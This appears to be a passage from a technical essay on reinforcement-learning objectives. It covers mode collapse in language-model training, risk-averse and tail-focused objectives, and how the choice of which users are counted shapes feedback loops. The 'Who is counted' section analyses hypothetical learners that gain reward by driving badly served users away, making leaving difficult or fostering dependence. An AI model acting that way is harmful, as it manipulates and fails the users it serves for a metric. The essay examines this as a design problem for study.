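In their model, a learner repeatedly picks one of several outcomes, and outcome i earns rᵢ on average. Each outcome has an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Raising zᵢ makes outcome i more common at the relative rate 1 − pᵢ and every other outcome less common at the relative rate pᵢ. Averaging reward times this rate, as in the shift term, gives

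∂J/∂zᵢ = Σₖ pₖrₖ(1[k = i] − pᵢ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ

Here r̄ is the mean reward and aᵢ, the advantage, is the outcome's margin over that mean. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which the learner takes exact and infinitely small gradient steps, each logit changes at this rate. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.3, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.7. Their logits rise at rates of 0.14 and 0.07, so the logarithm of their probability ratio grows at 0.07. The first outcome's logit rises faster only because that outcome is sampled twice as often. Solving the equations for later times gives the following path.

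| Time | Chance of a good outcome | First good outcome | Second good outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 62 | 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 530 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 |

The second outcome's probability rises while the bad outcome is disappearing, then falls. Someone who monitored only the rewards would miss the fall, because nearly all rewards are 1 by then.

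For ties, such ratios grow more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues claim, because the advantage of the good outcomes shrinks as the bad one disappears. In this example the ratio keeps growing, but eventually only as the square root of training time.

A more probable outcome can gain faster than a better one for a while. If the first outcome earned only 0.8, the two rates would be 0.108 and 0.074, so the worse outcome would gain faster. As the mean reward approaches 0.8, the worse outcome's advantage shrinks to zero, while the better one's is still 0.2. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that exact gradient ascent with softmax can still reach the best policy under certain conditions.

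### What the objective leaves open

If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and exact gradient flow leaves the policy unchanged, although Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) likewise point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy giving only correct answers maximises expected reward whether it always gives the same one or uses all of them equally. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when rewards vary little across the policy's own samples. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −⅓, so it rises tenfold if the variance is a thousand times smaller.

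The choice of algorithm matters too. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. This cancels the factor pᵢ, so each logit changes at rate aᵢ and

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

This is the replicator equation with outcomes in place of groups. Under it, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes stays constant, so the learner in the example would end up choosing the first good outcome two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time.

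Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) prove a similar result in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, for a learner that has to estimate its rewards from experience. The learner maximises expected reward without any bonus for variety, yet with high probability it stays within a fixed distance of the optimal policy that spreads its choices most evenly. The guarantee is loose, but it rules out complete collapse. With two equally good actions and a myopic learner, it ensures only that each action keeps a probability of at least about 0.9 per cent.

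If a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near a reference π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training, the best policy is

π*(o) ∝ π_ref(o) · e^(r(o)/β)

Outcomes with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their probabilities stay in the same proportion as in the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and the example's starting point as the reference, the optimal policy gives the two good outcomes probabilities of 66.7 and 33.3 per cent and the bad one about 0.01 per cent. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β tends to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

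*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective. If two correct answers earn equal reward and the reference policy favours one by 99 to 1, the optimal policy does too. If their rewards differ slightly, a weak KL penalty magnifies the difference. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

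Maximising expected reward requires the policy to concentrate on a single best outcome, however narrow its lead. But moving probability between exactly tied outcomes doesn't change expected reward. The drift between ties in the three-outcome example therefore comes from taking plain gradient steps in softmax logits, and the objective doesn't penalise it.

A model's limitations can make the problem worse. Dymetman considers five possible outputs, three of them correct, and two policies that a limited model might represent. One is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the reference proportions among correct answers. The other is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective because the small gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. A model flexible enough to represent the ideal policy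 would not face this choice.

### Collapse in language models

Ties in reward are common when developers train language models on mathematics or code, because a program typically gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. With 16 samples per question, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of groups, so it receives no reinforcement in those groups. Lochab and colleagues also started a small simulated learner with equal probabilities for all correct answers. One of these answers was sampled more often by chance, and the learner's probability became concentrated on it.

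d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that identifies which solution an answer uses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training. In the worst case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

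Leading models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of the benchmark's 128 harder graph problems, but those eight answers contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not test versions of such models from before reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show what caused the lack of variety.

Much of the drift happens after further training has stopped being useful. The learner in the three-outcome example starts with a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, so training can add little to what it can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most updates in standard training likewise add little. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues,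 2026) describes a method that reduces the pressure to drift by dividing a fixed total reward among the correct answers in each group, so that each success on an easy question earns less. The method improved accuracy, but it still treats all correct answers alike.

Jia and colleagues also tested a common remedy, a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. Two training runs had such a bonus for the first 500 steps. When it was removed, they drifted back towards the run without one and reached no higher accuracy. This fits Sinha and colleagues' view that entropy bonuses oppose the drift without removing its cause.

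d'Aliberti and colleagues had more success by storing one example of each distinct solution the model finds and training on all of them equally often. A solution then no longer needs to be popular to get practice. Across three model sizes, both accuracy and variety improved. The checker's rewards stayed the same, which suggests that the way the model learns from its samples causes much of the collapse, although the replay does add a term to the training objective.

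### Dividing rewards by popularity

Sinha and colleagues' own remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability and treats that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. The factor pᵢ cancels, leaving

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. In the three-outcome example R is 2, so the logits of the good outcomes rise at 0.6 and 0.8, and the rarer one catches up. The learner comes to rest when each probability equals rᵢ/R, which is one half for each good outcome.

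The same equation results from maximising Σᵢ rᵢ log pᵢ, so the method replaces the expected-reward objective rather than just correcting the algorithm. Under the new objective, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This can greatly reduce the mean reward when there are many mediocre outcomes. If one outcome earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best gets only one eleventh of the probability and the mean reward is 0.18. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original reward and adding a penalty that applies only to uneven probabilities among correct answers.

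Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in the group of samples. They added this to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. The table shows what share of the valid answers appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
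| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains depend on the settings. The 43.9 per cent for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability, and the figure was 17.6 per cent with groups of four. These scores also don't show how often the models' answers were valid.

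The method also helped in drug design, where chemists want many different candidates. Within 10,000 evaluations, a generative model found 1,580 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.85, compared with 418 under a standard method.

In another test, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarding outcomes, one by 35 different paths and the other by 7. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both outcomes early in training but ended up reaching the first almost every time, while with inverse probability scaling it reached the two about equally often. Part of the imbalance may arise because the bonus measures variety in paths rather than outcomes, since choosing evenly among all 42 paths would still lead to the first outcome 83 per cent of the time.

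### Keeping rare, excellent results

Mean-reward training can also lose outcomes that are better than the common ones. Ramasubramanian and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up factor for a correct one, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster.

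Suppose for simplicity that these are three outcomes and that all the faster rewrites are three times as fast. The mean reward is then about 0.30. The push on copying is 0.235 × 0.70, or 0.165, and the push on the faster rewrites is 0.021 × 2.70, or 0.057, so copying gets the stronger push although it earns a third as much. With exact gradients the faster rewrites would recover, because copying loses its advantage as the mean approaches 1. But training used only 16 samples per program, so once faster rewrites are down to one in a thousand, about 98 per cent of groups contain none.

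GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, did settle on copying. Over 98 per cent of their rewrites were correct, and their mean reward levelled off just below 1.

As an alternative, Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL). Expected reward is the area under p(τ), the probability that the reward exceeds the threshold τ. TailRL instead maximises the area under its logarithm:

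J_tail = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ

The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a threshold the policy exceeds 2 per cent of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it always exceeds.

This objective is closely linked to best-of-k, the expected reward of the best of k samples. The best sample exceeds τ unless all k fall short, so best-of-k equals the area under 1 − (1 − p(τ))ᵏ. Expanding the logarithm as log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ/k then gives

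∇J_tail = Σₖ (1/k) ∇Best-of-k

The term for k = 1 is the ordinary gradient of expected reward. The other terms give credit for improvements that help only when someone takes several samples and keeps the best. With N samples per input, training can estimate only the first N terms, so taking more samples both reduces noise and changes the objective. In the simplified programming example, the pushes on the two logits are as follows.

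| Objective | Copying | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| TailRL with 16 samples | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| TailRL with unlimited samples | 0.21 | 2.02 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. With 16 samples, the faster programs get a slightly larger push than copying, although copying is 11 times as common.

In the experiment, the best of 1,024 rewrites was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original under TailRL, compared with 0.98 times under GRPO and 0.96 times under RLOO. TailRL also reached a mean reward of 2.92, higher than the other two algorithms, although expected reward is the objective they optimise. Expected reward therefore didn't require copying, and GRPO and RLOO failed because of how they learned. More of TailRL's rewrites were incorrect, so somebody who runs the first one untested might be better off with a copy. Each method made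 one pass through the data, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to solve mazes written as text, varying how rare success was at the start. The initial chance of producing a shortest path ranged from about 1 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, only about one in 600 groups of 16 samples contains a shortest path. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting points, whereas TailRL did learn. When success was more common at the start, the three methods performed similarly.

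On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with a single try. But TailRL needed only 8 tries to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024, and 4 with a larger model.

TailRL does not solve the problem of ties. When every reward is 0 or 1, it reduces to an earlier method called MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate. For a single question, MaxRL's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of expected reward and differs only in length. The three-outcome learner would therefore pass through the same probabilities as before, only faster. MaxRL was one of the three algorithms in d'Aliberti and colleagues' comparisons, and it too generally reduced the variety of solutions.

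### A drift towards safe options

TailRL favours policies with a chance of very high rewards. The ε-greedy algorithm, which is simpler and widely used, has an unintended bias in the opposite direction. It records the average reward of each option, usually picks the option with the highest average, and picks at random with a small probability ε. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that it can come to avoid a risky option even when that option's expected reward is just as high.

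Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If good luck puts the risky option's average above zero, the learner keeps choosing it and soon collects enough data to correct the overestimate. If bad luck puts the average below zero, the learner tries the option only when it explores, so the underestimate lasts much longer. With an exploration rate, ε, of 10 per cent, the learner chooses the risky option in 95 per cent of rounds when its average is above zero and in 5 per cent when it is below. Over many long runs, the average is above zero only about 19 per cent of the time, and about 7 per cent when ε is 1 per cent.

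Haupt and Narayanan prove that if the exploration rate falls to zero slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring, the probability of choosing the safe option tends to 1. Their proof covers a safe option with a fixed payoff and risky ones with symmetric payoffs, but the bias also appeared in simulations with asymmetric payoffs. The learner's mean reward doesn't change, but the spread of its rewards shrinks. This may suit the learner's owner but harm the people the learner makes decisions about. For example, a lender's algorithm could turn away applicants from a group whose repayments vary more, even if they repay just as much on average.

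The bias can also make the learner prefer the worse option for a long time. In one simulation, the risky option gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, so it was better than the safe option by 0.1 on average, but the learner still favoured the safe one for many rounds.

One correction gives more weight to payoffs from choices that were unlikely when made. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the choice's probability makes the estimate fluctuate equally fast on both sides of zero, so the risky option is ahead half the time. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to remove bias from an estimate, overcorrects. With ε at 10 per cent, the risky option would then be ahead about 81 per cent of the time, and Haupt and Narayanan's simulations also show a preference for risk. Their proof for the square-root correction requires plenty of exploration and covers only two options, both with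 a mean payoff of zero and one with a fixed payoff. The correction failed in a simulation with a third option.

The other correction is UCB's bonus for rarely tried options. It works here because the payoff distributions stay the same, so a neglected option is just as good as before when the learner returns to it. Haupt and Narayanan prove that a large enough bonus makes the learner choose equally often among any number of options with the same mean. When they made the bonus a hundred times smaller in a simulation, the preference for the safe option returned.

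## Whether a different objective removes the problem

A designer who cares about the spread of rewards can try to put that concern into the reward and keep maximising the mean, for example by giving disastrous outcomes a very low reward. This works for many goals, including some that seem to be about more than an average. But it fails for others, and it does not settle whose rewards count towards the average.

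### Putting spread into the reward

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) work out which goals a designer can translate into expected reward. Their agent observes the usual state and its stock, which without discounting is a starting value plus all the rewards so far. It needs to know its stock because the value of a further reward can depend on what it already has. For example, an agent that must finish with 10 points should play safe in the last round if it already has 10, but may have to gamble if it has 5.

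Suppose the designer values a final total of C at f(C). To maximise expected utility, the average of f(C), the designer replaces each step's reward with

r̃ₜ₊₁ = f(Cₜ₊₁) − f(Cₜ)

where Cₜ is the stock at step t. When the agent adds these up, the intermediate terms cancel and only f(final stock) − f(starting stock) remains. An ordinary learner that maximises expected reward therefore maximises the expected utility. The growth reward that fixed the coin game is the case where f is the logarithm. For episodes of limited length without discounting, the method works for any f, provided the new rewards have finite averages. With discounting, f must also meet a scaling condition, which the distance from a target of zero satisfies but an exponential does not.

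Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no redefined reward can reproduce a goal that isn't an expected utility. If two policies have the same expected utility, a coin toss between them must have that expected utility too. A designer who wants returns of 0 and 1, each half the time, has a goal that breaks this rule. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from the goal, but a coin toss between them meets it exactly.

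Another goal that is not an expected utility treats every nonzero chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. An algorithm that tracks the whole return distribution can still optimise this goal when episodes have limited length. TailRL's objective is also not an expected utility in general, because it takes the logarithm of each tail probability.

Even when a suitable f exists, designers may not find it. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a car would have been acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk teenage drivers.

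### Variance penalties and CVaR

The simplest way to discourage spread is to maximise

E[r] − λ·Var(r)

where λ sets the price of variance. This objective fails the coin-toss test. At λ = 2, a policy that always earns 0 scores 0. So does a policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, since ½ − 2 × ¼ = 0. But a coin toss between the two earns 1 a quarter of the time and scores ¼ − 2 × 3⁄16 = −⅛. The penalty therefore ranks a policy that sometimes earns 1 and never less than 0 below one that always earns 0. Like the standard deviation, it also cannot tell Jackpot from Mishap.

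Conditional value at risk avoids both faults. If q(u) is the reward at quantile u, the average over the worst fraction τ of cases is

CVaR_τ = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ q(u) du = max over c of { c − (1/τ)·E[(c − r)₊] }

where (c − r)₊ is the amount by which the reward falls short of a threshold c. For the worst quarter of Mishap's outcomes, the best threshold is 0.55. The average shortfall is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so CVaR is 0.55 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.35.

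CVaR is not an expected utility, but the expression in brackets is an expected utility when the threshold c is fixed. A designer can therefore redefine the reward for each of many thresholds, solve each resulting problem and keep the best result. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this method gets arbitrarily close to the best CVaR if the thresholds are close enough together.

Either measure can reverse a learner's preference for a feedback loop. In an earlier example, a loop raised the mean reward by 0.018 but lowered the average over the worst tenth by 0.45. If the learner maximises the mean plus λ times that average, the loop lowers its objective once λ exceeds 0.04. With a variance penalty instead, λ must exceed about 0.74. In both cases, the learner avoids the loop only if it also accounts for how its actions change the distribution.

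### Robustness to an unknown response

To account for that effect, most methods need an estimate of the distribution map, which may be wrong. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, therefore minimise the worst expected loss over a whole set of maps. The set contains every map whose distribution stays within a KL divergence of ρ from the developer's estimate D(θ), for every θ. If the true map is in the set, the true loss can't exceed this worst case, which equals

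min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ·log E[e^(loss/μ)] + μρ }

with the average taken under D(θ). For a fixed μ, minimising this is the same as minimising E[e^(loss/μ)]. So this kind of robustness again amounts to an ordinary average of a transformed loss, one that gives large losses extra weight.

In a test on credit data, applicants altered three of their nine recorded features to look less risky. The developer assumed one strength of response, but the true strength could be higher or lower. The wider the range of possible strengths, the more the robust method could improve the worst case. In a second test, the ordinary method's map was correct, so that method necessarily did better. A third test used synthetic data with a majority and a minority group. As Xue and Sun increased the weight on large losses, the gap between the groups narrowed but the population's average loss rose. They chose the weight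 using a small sample in which each person's group was known, so the method still needed some demographic data.

Robustness is much less useful if the developer leaves out the shift term. In the section on retraining, the example with normally distributed outcomes had a mean and standard deviation both equal to 1 + 0.5θ. Suppose the developer minimises the average of e^(0.1 × loss). With the shift term, the best θ is about −0.26, slightly below the optimum of 0 for the ordinary loss. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.87, while the expected squared loss rises only from 2 to 2.03. If the developer leaves out the shift term by retraining repeatedly on the same robust loss and treating each round's data as fixed, the best prediction in each round is still the mean, because the normal distribution is symmetric. Retraining then ends at θ = 2, as it did with the ordinary loss.

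In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) study repeated robust retraining with a different kind of uncertainty set. They prove that the retraining converges to a robust version of a stable point, and they bound the distance between that point and the optimum. They also identify a setting in which robustness is equivalent to a quadratic penalty on the parameters.

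Developers can also avoid assuming in advance how the population will respond to a deployed model. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) estimates that response by comparing nearby deployments, but its objective is still the average loss.

### Estimating tails that move

Kurbucz (2026), in *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, combines the two concerns. The goal is to minimise

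E[cost] + λ·CVaR(cost)

when the decision changes the distribution of costs. Here CVaR is the average of the highest 5 per cent of costs, and λ is 0.7 in most of the experiments. The difficulty is that only about one simulated case in twenty falls in that tail, so testing each decision separately is expensive.

The method instead simulates one case for each of many different decisions. It fits a model of how the average and spread of the uncertain quantities change with the decision, then reuses the deviations from that model as scenarios for all the other decisions. It uses these scenarios to find promising decisions and refines the best of them on the simulator itself. For each small change in the decision, it reruns the simulation with the same random inputs, so the estimated gradient includes the shift in the distribution.

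On 60 random test problems, the method's average shortfall from the best known solution was 11.8 per cent on a normalised scale, compared with 22.3 to 42.3 per cent for five alternatives. On three problems set aside before testing, it did about as well as the refinement step alone.

Giving weight to the tail makes errors in the model matter more. In Kurbucz's guarantee for the fitted model, the possible error is proportional to 1 + λ/0.05, which is 15 when λ = 0.7 and 1 for the mean alone. The method also needs a simulator that responds to decisions as the real world does. An engineer may have one for a power grid, but nobody has a reliable one for the users of a chatbot.

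### Spread across reward signals

Some recent methods for language models penalise a different kind of spread. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train a model on several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. If training simply averages these, a very clear answer can make up for leaving out something important. Their method standardises the M signals across a group of answers, giving scores Zⱼ, and combines each answer's scores as

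A = −(1/k)·ln( (1/M) Σⱼ e^(−kZⱼ) )

For small k, this is roughly the mean of the scores minus k/2 times their variance, and for large k it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, an answer with scores of 1 and −1 gets −0.43, while one with two scores of 0 gets 0, although both have a mean of 0.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each. With the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, concentrating on low scores produced a peak of 0.254 on the HealthBench test, compared with 0.207 for averaging the standardised signals. By the end of training the scores were 0.217 and 0.042, so the main benefit was that performance deteriorated less. At 7 billion parameters, using a single overall grade for each answer did about as well by the end. Concentrating on low scores can also amplify errors. When the researchers made one criterion's labels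 random, that criterion received 1.2 times an equal share of the weight, and 2.1 times under a version that used only the lowest score.

The variance in this method is across the criteria for a single answer, so a model could satisfy all the criteria evenly for most people and still serve a minority badly.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem. Its framework can apply CVaR and similar measures across prompts, groups of annotators or competing answers, though the paper focuses on competing answers. In its experiments, safety improved without a statistically significant drop in how often raters preferred the model's answers. But the preferences and the mix of prompts and annotators stay fixed, so the method cannot account for users who change or leave.

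### Who is counted

When users can leave, risk aversion can strengthen the incentive behind a feedback loop. Suppose 75 per cent of users each yield a reward of 0.8, the other 25 per cent each yield 0.4, and the second group then leaves.

| Rewards averaged over | Mean before | Mean after | Worst quarter before | Worst quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
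| Original users, with leavers at zero | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

A learner that anticipates departures gains 0.1 from driving the second group out if it maximises the mean over current users, and 0.4 if it maximises CVaR over their worst quarter. A variance penalty also favours driving the group out, because the remaining users all yield the same reward.

Redefining the reward cannot reverse this as long as 0.8 still rates above 0.4, because the departure improves the bottom of the distribution over current users and makes no part of it worse. If the distribution instead covers all the original users, with those who left counted as zero, the departure worsens the bottom without improving any other part, so the same objectives all penalise it. In this example, the choice of population determines whether the learner has an incentive to keep the group, and the risk measure affects only the strength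 of that incentive.

A risk-averse learner without the shift term has no incentive to drive users out. It also gives more weight to badly served users while they remain, as the robust remedy for retention did. Context swapping is also meant to remove the incentive, but neither approach makes current users a better basis for measurement.

Giving users who leave a score of zero is also a choice. If they find another service worth 0.6, leaving was good for them and the mean over the original users rises to 0.75, but a platform rarely knows how users fare after they leave. A learner that counts every departure as a total loss also has a reason to make leaving difficult or to encourage dependence, which is a serious drawback for a chatbot.

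A fixed list of original users also ignores newcomers. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a recommender with a constant inflow of users, half from a segment it serves well and half from one it serves badly. Users are less likely to leave when recommendations are good, so three quarters of those present at any time come from the well-served segment. In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality for the badly served segment from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment from 0.75 to 0.70.

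| Averaged over | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Users present during a short test | 0.625 | 0.637 |
| Users present in the long run | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Newcomers | 0.500 | 0.570 |

A short A/B test would favour the new algorithm, and the share of users leaving would also fall, from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. But the platform eventually has 3.5 per cent fewer users, so Ma treats the change as a mistake. The average newcomer still gets better recommendations than before. The long-run average falls partly because more users from the badly served segment now stay.

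### What designers can measure

A designer can make departures visible by choosing a fixed cohort of users at the start and keeping all of them in the figures, including those who leave. A holdout group, chosen at random to stay on the old system, shows what would have happened without the change. Suppose the new system drives out the low group in the 75/25 example while the holdout loses nobody. Comparing only the remaining users shows a gain of 0.1, but comparing everyone originally assigned, with leavers counted as zero, shows a loss of 0.1.

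Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list this survivorship bias among several problems with long tests at Microsoft. Another is that websites often recognise people by browser cookies, which don't reliably last. They warn that such problems may affect a long-run result more than the change being tested does. But short tests can also mislead. If a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, and only later abandon the engine.

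Designers can also track quantiles of a cohort's rewards over time, not just the mean. In the 75/25 example, the reward at the tenth percentile of the original users falls from 0.4 to 0. Estimating low quantiles takes a lot of data, since the worst 5 per cent of 1,000 users is only 50 people. Quantiles can also stay the same while individuals trade places, so designers also need to track each person's rewards. Even data on a complete cohort can be misleading if the system has changed its members' standards, as it did with Bob.

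LinkedIn offers the best evidence that a company can monitor spread routinely. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it measured inequality in thousands of A/B tests over more than a year. They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed for incomes:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of x)

Here x is a user's level of activity, such as visits, and ε measures the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. An increase of 0.01 means roughly that the decision-maker would rather give up 1 per cent of all visits than introduce the feature. Every month, staff reviewed the tests with the largest effects on inequality and asked the teams responsible whether those effects were intended. Often they were not. One feature promotion appeared harmless on average but made engagement more unequal, and the company eventually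 cancelled it.

The index also depends on who is counted. In the 75/25 example with ε = 0.5, it is 0.018 before the low group leaves. Afterwards it falls to 0 if only the remaining users are counted, but rises to 0.25 if all the original users are counted. Saint-Jacques and colleagues discuss a similar problem with tests that exclude the least active members. A feature can make the tested members more equal while widening the gap between them and everyone else, so the researchers also estimate its effect across the whole site. Their examples show that monitoring changed decisions, but not that inequality on LinkedIn fell over time. The examples also measure inequality in activity, which may not reflect how much people benefit.

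Choices about what to optimise and measure are easy to forget as a system changes. Gilbert and colleagues propose recording them in Reward Reports, which designers update throughout the system's life. In these reports, designers explain what the system optimises, why they chose that objective, what feedback they expect and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Existing documents such as model cards describe a particular model, so even a series of them may not explain how one version's effects shaped the next. Designers could also record in a Reward Report whether averages include people who have left.

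There is little evidence that Reward Reports change what designers do. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Project Flow, and set up a public repository for further contributions. The examples show that the format can describe very different systems, but not that a company has used a report to detect a harmful loop or change an objective.
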